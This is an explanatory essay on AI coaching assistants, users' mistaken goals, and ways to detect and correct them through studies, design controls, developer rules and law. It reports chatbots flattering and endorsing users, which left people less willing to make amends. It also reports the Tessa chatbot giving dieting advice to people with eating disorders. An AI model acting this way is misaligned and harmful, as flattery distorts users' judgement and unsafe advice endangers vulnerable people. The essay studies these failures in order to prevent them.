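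In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

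| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right, after endorsement compared with criticism | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or from AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point, respectively, on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source changed its effect on people's judgment.

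People still preferred the adviser that endorsed them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted it more. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair, which suggests that asking users whether an assistant is biased won't reveal the problem.

The comparison adviser was not neutral, so these experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. The researchers also chose real conflicts that were ambiguous, and no one established who was right in them, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

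Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, among them Cheng and Lee, did include a neutral adviser in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot used it every other day for three weeks to discuss personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits.

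People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also had stronger intentions to act on the advice, though they were no more certain of their views. But they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. That difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. A comparison group matters here because a participant who rated her social life 5.5 could hardly have known that it might have been 5.7 with a different chatbot, and her opinion of the chatbot would not have revealed a problem.

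Some of the team's other results suggest less harm than Cheng and colleagues' experiments did. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that the critical adviser produced some of the earlier contrast, although blame and perspective-taking are different measures from feeling right or wanting to make amends.

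In another experiment, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed their situation enough. The same could happen with goals. If Ruth's coach praises her diet, she may not mention it to the friend who would have asked why she looks so tired.

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

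### Why approval ratings reward agreement

Suppose 100 people each bring a goal to a coach, and 60 of the goals are sound and 40 misspecified. One version of the coach praises every goal, and 90% of its users approve. A second version praises the sound goals and questions the others. Of the 40 people it questions, only 70% approve, but half switch to a sound goal. Three months later, 90% of the people who pursued a sound goal are glad they did, compared with 20% of those who pursued a misspecified one.

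| Version of the coach | Approve straight away | Glad three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Praises every goal | 90 | 54 + 8 = 62 |
| Questions misspecified goals | 54 + 28 = 82 | 54 + 18 + 4 = 76 |

A developer who compares the two versions by approval will keep the one that leaves more people with goals they regret. The numbers are invented, but the preference for agreement in the first column appeared in both sets of experiments.

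Training on human ratings can have the same effect even if no developer chooses it. If people prefer praise, training rewards the coach more for praising a goal, whether or not the goal is good, so the coach learns not to question misspecified goals.

It is less clear how strongly this happens in practice. Sharma and colleagues used a model to help write 360 test prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each prompt, and a *preference model*, which predicts the replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in training, picked the best. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of bad picks changed little when the preference model had more replies to choose from, so it didn't noticeably reward the fault, but it didn't remove it. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent,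 which could have hidden a modest effect.

### A procedure for finding mistaken goals

The evidence supports a procedure that combines a comparison group, a delayed check and a question about values. A developer or an independent researcher could run it as follows:

1. Before the first conversation, ask people what matters to them. When they set a goal, record their reason for it as well.
2. Assign people at random to the assistant or to an alternative, such as a written goal-setting questionnaire or a version that neither praises nor criticises.
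3. Some months later, after a break from the assistant, contact everyone, including those who gave up. Ask whether they reached the goal and whether they would choose it again.
4. Show them the reason they gave at the start. Ask whether the goal served it and whether it still matters to them.

Ruth would answer that she lost the 10 kg but did not gain the energy she wanted, that she still wants it, and that she would not choose the diet again. Together, these answers suggest a misspecified goal. Someone who is glad they had a goal but no longer cares about the original reason for it has probably changed, for better or worse, and the developer should look at how the assistant influenced them. If Ruth had torn a ligament, she could say that the running goal had served her well until then.

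Her answers still wouldn't show that the assistant was to blame, because she might have chosen the same diet without it. If regret is just as common in the comparison group, the assistant probably isn't adding to it or preventing it.

Such a trial would need answers from about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 20% to 25%. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, 71% of participants returned after only two weeks. At that rate, each group would have to start with more than 1,500 people, and those who didn't reply might be the ones with the most regrets.

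Each part of the procedure has some support, but none of the trials described so far combined them. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral comparison for three weeks without asking about goals. Chi and colleagues followed up on goals but asked mainly whether people had acted on them. GROW recorded values first and had no comparison group. Researchers have not yet tested whether people's answers in step 3 reliably identify misspecified goals, or how long to wait before asking.

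The break from the assistant also needs testing, because evidence from Rahman and colleagues suggests that a chat's influence can last anywhere from minutes to weeks. Step 4 might introduce its own bias, since people who see their original reason may defend it to seem consistent.

Even a well-run questionnaire would miss some mistakes, because it relies on what people believe about their own lives. If Ruth still thinks her weight is making her tired, she may report that the diet was a good idea and that she needs to lose another 5 kg. To catch that error, the researchers would need other evidence, such as a record of how little she has been sleeping.

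## How users correct and control the assistant

Ruth has already finished the diet when a researcher asks whether she would choose it again. She could have stopped sooner if the coach had let her say in April that something was wrong and had helped her work out what. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) proposes conversations for this purpose, called *alignment dialogues*, in which the user and the assistant find and fix a mismatch between the support the assistant gives and what the user wants.

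### Three mismatches and what causes them

Chen and colleagues have in mind assistants that help people exercise or eat better, and they distinguish three kinds of mismatch:

- **Support and need.** The assistant reminds Ruth to run at 6 a.m., but she needs a reminder in the evening.
- **User model and self-image.** The assistant's records describe her as someone who wants to be thin, but she sees herself as someone who wants energy.
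- **Actual and desired behaviour.** She means to run and stays on the sofa.

The first kind includes the other two, because a wrong user model or a lapse usually means that Ruth needs different support. An assistant can't directly observe how she thinks of herself, and a skipped run is only a clue, so it depends on her to tell it about a mismatch.

Mismatches arise when the assistant reasons badly, when it has misunderstood the user from the start, or when there is a change in the user's context (it rains), internal state (she is stressed or ill) or desired behaviour (she wants something else). The right repair depends on the cause. If it rains, the assistant should move today's run, but if the user has a new goal, it should rewrite the user model.

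In Chen and colleagues' example, a user named John tells his assistant his ideal exercise schedule and asks for reminders. Later he says that he doesn't like the schedule, and the assistant asks whether he has lost his motivation to exercise. He hasn't, but he wants more variety, so he asks it to add swimming and make its suggestions more random. The question lets the assistant find out whether John only dislikes the plan or has given up the goal, in which case adding swimming would not have helped.

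This is mostly a *support conversation*, which is about the plan. The assistant might reschedule an activity, cancel it or try to persuade the user to do it. If that isn't enough, it can move to a *user model conversation* about what matters to the person and why, and then update its records or drop the subject. John's request changes his future schedule, so it also changes the user model, but the assistant never learns why he wants variety. If he took up exercise to see his friends, swimming alone may soon bore him too.

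### What people disliked about these conversations

Chen and colleagues showed sample dialogues to 13 adults in two online focus groups. The participants averaged 26 years old and came from the researchers' own networks and social media. They read six scenarios about diet and exercise. In most of them, a change or a wrong user model caused a mismatch. In one scenario, the assistant gave the right support by accident, and in another it was deliberately pushy.

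Participants objected to wording that made them feel judged, such as "cheat meal". They also disliked being offered a "bland diet" to make up for a treat, which sounded like punishment. One was annoyed by the phrase "you set this goal". Another complained that the assistant suggested a second outdoor activity after the user had refused to run in the rain. Participants wanted sympathy, alternatives and factual reasons for the advice.

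Participants reacted worst when the assistant moved from the plan to their values. Some didn't see why it was asking, and one felt guilty when asked whether health mattered more than comfort. This is a problem for finding misspecified goals through conversation, because the discussion of values is where Ruth would say she wanted energy.

Many participants asked why the system couldn't learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues suspect a trade-off between privacy, effort and accuracy, since an assistant that neither tracks people nor asks them questions will know little about them. Participants also disagreed about how much effort they wanted to make. One wanted the assistant to ask about exercise every time, even on tiring days, while another wanted it to move the workout without asking.

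These were reactions to scripts about fictional people, and better wording might prevent some of them. The same group later tested three ways of asking in an experiment with 234 people. For Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, each participant named a health goal and three situations that might make it hard to keep to. A chatbot then discussed one of the situations in one of three styles:

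- A chain of open questions, mostly asking why something mattered.
- Three open questions about the people involved, the circumstances and the person's values, with an explanation of each topic.
- The same three questions with lists of answers to choose from.

The style of questioning made no detectable difference to shame or guilt, although the researchers had expected the chain of questions to cause more of both. People who answered the chain felt less pride than those who answered the three open questions (2.57 against 2.89 out of 5). They also rated the conversation lower, though the effect on ratings varied with education. People who chose from lists thought the chatbot's summary of their reasons was less complete. The three open questions therefore look like the best compromise. They asked about values directly, which the focus groups had disliked, but the accompanying explanation may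 have made them easier to accept.

The chatbot didn't change anyone's support after the conversation, so the experiment shows how an assistant might collect people's reasons, but not whether it can use them to fix a mismatch.

### Working back from a stated goal

An alignment dialogue usually begins after something has gone wrong, but in the method from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), the assistant asks questions before it acts. The paper argues that people misstate their goals partly because they have false beliefs about what the system will do. In its example, someone asks a household robot for tea, expecting it to climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb, and it uses the nearest leaves, which are poor.

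The robot asks about particular outcomes, one at a time, because a user asked "is that all you want?" wouldn't mention things they can't imagine happening any other way. For example, nobody thinks to specify that tea should contain water. To choose which outcomes to ask about, the robot needs a plan that the user believes would work, a model of what it can do, and a model of what the user *thinks* it can do.

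Suppose Ruth asks a planning assistant to put three runs a week in her calendar. She suggests that it move her late shift on Tuesday to the morning, invite her daughter to every run, and book 4 p.m. on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. She doesn't know that it has no access to her work rota. If it considered only the stated goal, it could book three solo runs at dinner time. With Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm, it would do this instead:

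1. It checks that three runs a week are possible. They are.
2. It simulates Ruth's plan as she imagines it. The result is three runs, with her daughter on all of them, all finished before dinner, and an early shift on Tuesday. The method assumes that everything she wants is somewhere on this list.
3. It checks whether it can deliver the whole list. If it could, it would do so without asking anything, but it can't move the shift.
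4. It asks whether she would mind if the shift stayed late. She wouldn't, so it drops that outcome and tries the rest. Her daughter is free only on the three days Ruth named, so the rest is still impossible.
5. It asks whether she would mind if her daughter didn't come on every run. She wouldn't, so it books three runs at 4 p.m. on days when Ruth is free. It doesn't have to ask about dinner, because the plan already protects it.

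If Ruth had insisted on the early shift, the assistant would have reported that no plan existed. It asks the most informative question first, using the estimate

V_Q(f) = p·V(yes) + (1 − p)·V(no)

Here p is the probability that outcome f is part of Ruth's goal. V(yes) and V(no) estimate how certain the assistant would be about whether it can deliver her goal after learning that f does or does not matter to her. The assistant asks about the shift first because the search ends if the shift matters to her.

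The assistant estimates p from the length of her plan:

p ∝ e^(−β·|C − C_f|)

C is the number of steps in Ruth's plan, and C_f is the number in the shortest plan that she would expect to achieve both the stated goal and f. β represents how consistently she chooses efficient plans. Her plan has five steps, while a plan that included only the runs and her daughter would have four. With β at 1, including her daughter gets a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37. Finishing before dinner needs no extra step, so the shortest plan has three steps and the weight is only e^(−2), or 0.14. The family dinner therefore looks more like an accident than something Ruth wants. The assistant protects it only because it tries to keep every outcome that she hasn't ruled out.

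Ruth meant that her daughter could miss the odd run, but the algorithm treats each outcome as either required or not. So after step 5, it could book the runs on three days when her daughter is never free.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods. They removed one condition from each true goal and gave a simulated user false beliefs about the rules. In 13 problems, the program found a suitable plan without asking anything. In the other 12, it averaged between 2.6 and 29.3 questions, and few people would answer 29 questions about their calendar. It sometimes saved many questions (asking 29.3 instead of 55) and sometimes hardly any (7.3 instead of 8).

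In the tea example, the program needed 4.2 questions on average. Under the formula as printed, it should have asked about the ladder first and needed only one answer, so it may not have ordered its questions as intended. No people took part in any of these tests, and the simulated user answered every question correctly.

The method also assumes that a stated goal is incomplete but never wrong. If Ruth mistakenly expected weight loss to give her energy, an assistant with this information could usefully ask whether she would mind losing 10 kg and staying tired. If she said she would mind, the algorithm would look for a plan that achieved both the weight loss and the energy, but it could never drop the weight loss as unnecessary.

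### Showing users whether the assistant is meeting their goals

Users can correct an assistant more easily if they can see where it has gone wrong. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat window that shows how each reply handles the user's goals. These are requests, questions, offers and suggestions within the conversation, such as a request for a friendlier tone, rather than life goals. A second language model extracts them from the user's messages, merges them with earlier ones, and labels each reply as confirming, contradicting or ignoring each goal. The labels appear as green, red and yellow icons, which users can click for an explanation that quotes the reply.

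Twenty people, mostly students in computing fields, had 15 minutes to write an article with a chatbot for two imaginary bosses. The bosses had six goals between them, and some of the goals conflicted. Ten participants used OnGoal, and ten saw the same goals without the verdicts. Those with OnGoal found the task less mentally demanding (2.7 against 3.9) and said reviewing the conversation took less effort (2.0 against 3.2 out of 5). They also experimented more with how they phrased their requests.

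They were also more likely to think the chatbot had met their goals (4.5 against 4.1 out of 5). Yet the model that judged the replies confirmed about the same number of the six goals in both groups, 3.7 with OnGoal and 3.8 without. The display may therefore have made people feel more successful without improving the article. The ratings are also uncertain. Coscia and colleagues treat a difference as significant if the confidence intervals don't overlap, and those for reviewing effort and for meeting goals overlap slightly.

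The verdicts could also influence the people who were supposed to check them. One participant read the explanation and decided that a goal had been met after all. Another described "fighting the LLM" over what they wanted. Participants rated the verdicts' accuracy at only 2.9 out of 5, but were more confident in their own judgement when it matched the system's.

A coach could use a similar display for life goals. If Ruth's list included dinner with her children, the icon beside it would turn red in the first week of her diet. But the display would cover only the goals on her list, and the coach would need to judge her week more reliably than OnGoal judged an article.

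### Five further controls

Designers can give users other ways to correct an assistant, which vary in how much work they require and how much evidence supports them.

| Control | Cost to the user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among suggestions | Comparing options each time | Lieder and colleagues proposed it for their goal assistant without testing it |
| Editing the user model | Finding, reading and updating entries | Coscia and colleagues built buttons for editing goals but switched them off in their study |
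| Setting review dates | A few minutes on each date | Chen and colleagues included regular check-ins in their design, but their participants only read scripts |
| Pausing | A moment, then remembering to restart | A focus-group participant asked for a way to call off a day's reminders |
| Binding one's later self | Not getting something one wants now | Carroll and colleagues discussed binding instructions in theory |

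Choice helps only if at least one option is good. If a coach offers Ruth a strict diet, a stricter diet and a fasting app, she will make the same mistake whichever she picks. At least one option should serve the reason behind her goal in a different way, such as going to bed earlier. In the CHI trial, feedback on people's own goals also worked better than ready-made suggestions, so letting Ruth revise her goal may help more than giving her more options.

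An editable user model would let Ruth correct the assistant without waiting for it to ask. A useful entry would show what the assistant believes, where the belief came from and when it was last confirmed. Ruth might find "wants to lose 10 kg, stated in March" next to "likes takeaways, inferred from orders" and delete the second. The assistant would have to remember the deletion, or it would infer the same preference from her next order. She should also be able to see which advice changes as a result, since editing an entry gives her no control if it doesn't affect the advice.

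Designers can let users check and correct some systems more easily than others. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026) describes a prototype that turns people's answers into simple statements, such as one linking an activity to a value. It updates these statements during the conversation and uses them with medical and behavioural knowledge to make choices such as the gym or a walk with friends. Designers could show such statements to users fairly easily. The Oralytics algorithm used one set of learned numbers for all its patients, so no patient had an entry of their own to correct.

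Even a readable user model takes time to check. When Chen compared ways of presenting dialogues to third-party professionals, the full text kept the nuance but was slow to read, while summaries were quicker but risked oversimplifying. Ruth would probably face the same choice if she looked at her own records. Even careful editing of those records wouldn't let her correct a misspecified objective, because the designers set it. For instance, the designers of a to-do list algorithm choose the value it assigns to leisure.

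Review dates require less attention. When Ruth sets her goal in March, the coach could ask her to pick a date in April and write down what she hopes to notice by then. In April, the coach would show her the note and ask whether she has more energy. The date has to come early enough for her to change course. If the coach asked every day, she would probably stop reading the question.

Pausing is the quickest control, and Ruth can use it without knowing what is wrong. It also gives people an alternative to giving up the assistant. One participant in the focus groups said they would uninstall an app that carried on after they had told it to stop. A pause shouldn't count as a failure in the assistant's records, because the assistant would then have a reason to talk Ruth out of pausing.

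### Instructions that bind and instructions that expire

Binding instructions are the hardest control to design because they work by taking control away from the user later. One compromise would be to let Alice cancel her ban on fast food at any time, but have the cancellation take effect a day later, and only if she still wants it. A day is usually long enough for a craving to pass, and a real change of mind should last longer than that.

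The right delay depends on what the instruction is for. A day might be enough for food but not for a decision to give up a course during a bad week of exams. It would be safer to delay both tightening and relaxing a rule, with an exception for anyone who feels ill or has been injured. Delaying only the relaxing of rules would suit Alice, but Ruth could impose a crash diet on herself in a moment of disgust and then have to wait to escape it. Binding instructions should have a review date so that they don't stay in force after the reasons for them have gone.

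In practice, an assistant can restrict only its own actions. If it refuses to order Alice a burger, she can open another app, so the refusal takes away little of her freedom but may also do little to help her. The refusal would be more restrictive if the assistant controlled her money or her only means of ordering food, and the case for giving her a quick way to override it would then be stronger.

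### Can a misled user correct the mistake?

All these controls rely on the user's judgement, which may be the source of the error. If Ruth is sure her weight makes her tired, she could edit the user model to say so, choose the strictest diet on the menu and tell the coach to stop asking about sleep. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most people who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. More control might only help such people pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

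One reply is that nobody knows better than users what they need. Chen and colleagues treat users as the ultimate source on this, but leave open whether an assistant should serve what people want now or what they need in the long term. A developer may profit from Ruth's subscription, and an algorithm has only partial information about her. The prototype that recommended goals in 2022 did worse than picking at random from people's own lists, so its results don't support letting software overrule them.

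But this reply treats two kinds of knowledge as one. Ruth is the best authority on whether energy for her family matters more to her than her weight, but not on why she is tired. She may learn more about that from a sleep record or a blood test than from introspection. Her diet rests on a factual mistake, so the objection applies to it. If she understood the facts and still preferred to be thin and tired, the reply would be much more convincing.

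An assistant can respect this difference by challenging Ruth's beliefs but leaving the decision to her. On the review date, it could show her sleep, weight and tiredness on the same chart and ask what she makes of them. If she still wants to continue, it could suggest that she see a doctor before she loses any more weight, and it could decline to plan anything dangerous.

That won't work as well for someone like Bob, whose standards the system has changed. A record of what he wanted earlier and some time away from the system would give him a chance to reconsider, but he might see no reason to try either. He also can't tell from his own conversations whether the system is changing thousands of other people in the same way. Only someone with access to many users' conversations could find that out.

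## Oversight by developers, professionals and law

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline after it gave weight-loss advice. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version they built and tested could only choose among prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for these users.

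In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, so Tessa could now compose replies that no expert had read. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would have refused. In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The public accounts don't settle who was right.

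Sharon Maxwell, a consultant on eating disorders who had struggled with one for years, found the problem by asking Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, how it supported people with eating disorders and then pressing it for details. Tessa told her she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and advised her to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. After Maxwell described this on Instagram, a NEDA vice president called her account "a flat out lie", The Daily Dot reported. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

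Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, had already complained in October 2022 that Tessa told her to swap "unhealthy" snacks for fruit. Rauws attributed that reply to the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that early in 2023 a generated answer broke NEDA's guidelines and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson didn't know which incident he meant. The generative feature was still running when Maxwell tried it.

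### What Tessa's users could not have caught

A user could have stopped talking to Tessa or told it that it had misunderstood her, but she couldn't have seen that Cass had changed the software or that the dieting tips were not part of the programme the researchers had tested. As Maxwell pointed out, the advice would sound harmless to most people. If Ruth starts at the beginning of March, losing 10 kg by June means losing about 1.7 pounds a week, which is within Tessa's range. For someone with an eating disorder, the same target can feed the illness, and she may welcome it for that reason, so her satisfaction and adherence could both have been high.

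Maxwell recognised the mistake because she knew the illness and didn't depend on the answer. No organisation can rely on such a person turning up. Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa was due to replace NEDA's helpline staff on 1 June, which would have removed some of the people best placed to hear about bad advice. (Thompson later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions.)

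Two ordinary precautions might have caught the problem earlier. NEDA and Cass could have agreed to require written approval for any change in how Tessa produced its replies, and clinicians could have sent the chatbot a fixed set of test messages after every change. Those messages should include "I hate my body", which Tessa failed to respond to when Gizmodo tested it before the withdrawal, and Maxwell's opening question. The clinicians would also have needed to check the prewritten replies, since one of those may have caused Ostroff's complaint.

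### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Many AI coaches run on a general model from another company, so that company's rules affect them too. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five organising values, including faithfulness to human intent, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

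*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to Ruth's diet. OpenAI doesn't want a model to follow instructions literally, seek immediate approval, or privately decide what somebody "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond given information they lack or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

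Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives another example very close to Alice's fast food. A user asks ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate dessert. ChatGPT should ask one question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the order is for cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. Alice wanted her assistant to refuse, but under this rule it would only remind her once. That protects the later Alice's freedom, but it is much weaker than a one-day delay, because she may well still have the craving when she answers.

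OpenAI also limits how a model may use what it remembers. A model helping someone compare job offers can consider that they once said they wanted predictable hours, provided it shows this assumption and lets them correct it, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI's rules for teenagers are stricter and put safety above helpfulness and freedom. Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness* reports that ChatGPT should encourage teenagers to seek support from trusted adults and offline relationships, and not present itself as a substitute.

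Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to look beyond a user's immediate request to their final goals, unstated standards, right to make decisions about their own lives and long-term flourishing. Claude can disagree openly with a decision that is the user's to make, but should respect their wishes. The document warns against flattery and against encouraging isolation or unhealthy patterns, but it also calls moralising disrespectful.

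| Issue | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about the user's own life | Help the user to understand and choose | Voice any concerns, then respect the choice |
| A request that conflicts with the user's longer-term aims | Point out the conflict and help the user reflect, but leave the decision to them | Give weight to long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests, without paternalism |
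| Engagement | Don't push a paid plan on a free user who is short of money and has simple needs | Be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is |
| Reliance | Encourage teenagers to seek support offline | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection |

Under either text, an assistant should tell Ruth that skipping dinner may leave her more tired, ask whether the diet serves her purpose, and leave the choice to her. The test for reliance is harder to apply. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Relying on Claude is fine for that person, but not for someone who has said they want to improve. So a coach that plans all Ruth's runs could be helping her or holding her back, depending on whether she wants to learn to plan them herself. If she hasn't said, Claude has to predict what she would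 endorse, and it could be wrong.

Mowshowitz criticises many of OpenAI's new examples, including the one about cupcakes, because their answers are too obvious to guide a model through difficult cases. Neither company has published a worked answer for someone like Derek, who wanted to be a poet and then hated it. It is hard to see how a rule could supply one without the value judgement that Carroll and colleagues described.

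Ruth's instructions also rank below those of the company that sells her the coach. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave developers' instructions priority over users' and allowed developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restricted users too much would lose out to competitors. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version. Anthropic likewise lets a business restrict what Claude does, though it guarantees users some protections that the business can't remove. A company could therefore tell its coach to discuss only exercise, and Ruth might never learn of the instruction. A company may well lose customers if its coach refuses too much, but competition offers less protection against a coach that agrees too much, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot.

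### Do the models follow these rules?

Neither company claims that its models fully comply. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them. Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

*SpecEval* (2025), an earlier independent audit, tested 16 models from six developers. One model answered test prompts and another judged how well each answer followed a written rule. For the main results, each company's own model judged compliance with that company's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Spec. Scores were lower on some important rules, such as the one against political manipulation.

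Both companies have since replaced those models and rewritten those rules. A judge model from the same company may also share the blind spots of the model it grades. The average score is weak evidence about any single rule, because a model could break one rule in twenty every time and still score 95%.

Anthropic's own data are more recent and closer to the subject. Its grader found sycophancy in guidance conversations from March and April 2026, after the company had published a constitution that tells Claude to avoid it. Sharma and colleagues measured rates of potential distortion in data from the month before the constitution was published, so their results can't be used to test it. The grader's finding shows that Claude sometimes departed from the rules, but not how it handles a request that conflicts with a user's own longer-term aims.

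Researchers could turn OpenAI's dessert example into a direct test. They would give an assistant a standing instruction from the user, then a request that breaks it, and record whether the assistant asks once and then complies. In matched cases, the request would only appear to break the instruction, as with the cupcakes, and the assistant should not ask. Reporting both error rates would show whether an assistant neglects people's longer-term aims or nags them.

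### Proposals that go beyond the developers' rules

Gabriel and colleagues recommended in 2024 that relationships with assistants should benefit users, preserve their autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. To act on this, developers need to tell dependence from ordinary use. Anthropic contrasts a person who asks "should I send this now?" with one who delegates all decisions to Claude. Ruth's coach could check for dependence by occasionally asking her to draft next week's plan herself. If she could do this in March but can't in June, the coach has reason to do less for her.

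Gabriel and colleagues also called for robust safeguards against inappropriate influence, because an assistant that converses naturally and knows its users well has more ways to sway them. Users may not notice this influence, so developers would have to look for it. They could measure people's values before and after several weeks of use, and record what the assistant said and left out whenever someone changed a goal.

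The same work identifies an *evaluation gap*, in which researchers mostly test the model alone and so can miss failures that arise from how people use it. For example, Tessa's advice to "lose 1 to 2 pounds a week" might have passed a general test of nutrition advice, because the danger came from who was reading it. To close the gap, developers would have to test assistants with the people likely to use them, and with professionals who know what could harm those people. Gabriel and colleagues also want public scrutiny and accountability. In practice, that would mean giving outside researchers access to some conversation data, which is hard to reconcile with the privacy of people who discuss their marriages and health.

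A more recent proposal would use AI to protect people from their own mistakes. Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* summarises five design sketches by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The tools are meant to help people to act in ways they'll feel good about later. Three of them bear on personal goals:

- *Aligned recommender systems* would learn from what users endorse in the long term and not from short-term engagement. Developers would have to collect those later judgements, which arrive slowly and only from people who reply.
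- *Reflection scaffolding* would work like a patient coach that asks probing questions, picks up on a person's words and tone, and pushes back where that would help. Its training would have to reward useful disagreement even when users prefer praise.
- *Guardian angels* would warn people who are about to do something they could seriously regret, and help them think it through. Such a tool would need to observe much of a person's life and to predict regret accurately.

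Accuracy is hard to achieve because serious regrets are rare. Suppose a guardian angel watches 1,000 decisions, of which Ruth would seriously regret 10. It catches 8 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. She gets about 58 warnings, about 50 of them false alarms. After a few weeks she may ignore them all, including the one about her diet. Designers could reduce the false alarms by limiting warnings to a few large, hard-to-reverse decisions, but the angel would then miss some mistakes.

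Training a guardian angel to minimise regret could also create an incentive to influence people, since it could reduce regret by persuading them that their decisions had turned out well. Forethought presents these ideas as sketches for others to build on and reports no trials.

### What the law covers

Developers can rewrite their own rules whenever they like, but they can't rewrite the law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and bans certain manipulative systems outright. The main ban covers a system only if all of the following are true:

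1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban, which also has a significant-harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

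Sycophancy is a difficult case. A coach that praises every goal may impair people's judgement, and the law covers effects as well as aims. But a court would have to decide whether flattery that a model learned in training is "purposefully" manipulative, and whether it caused significant harm. Spending a year in evening classes without much interest probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

Medical-device rules depend mainly on what the maker says the product is for. In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate a disease, but software intended for lifestyle and well-being is not. US law similarly excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing a disease. These rules therefore usually don't cover an AI coach sold to help people get fitter, but they do cover one sold to treat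 obesity or binge eating. The maker of a covered product may have to provide clinical evidence and monitor the product after release, although US regulators choose not to enforce their requirements for much low-risk software.

| Case | EU ban on manipulation | Medical-device rules |
|---|---|---|
| A coach hides a serious risk in order to sell a supplement | Probably applies if significant harm is likely | Apply only if the coach has a medical purpose |
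| An app claims to treat binge eating | Doesn't apply to the claim itself | Apply |
| A chatbot openly gives dieting tips to people with eating disorders | Probably doesn't apply, unless it exploits their vulnerability | Depend on what its maker says it is for |
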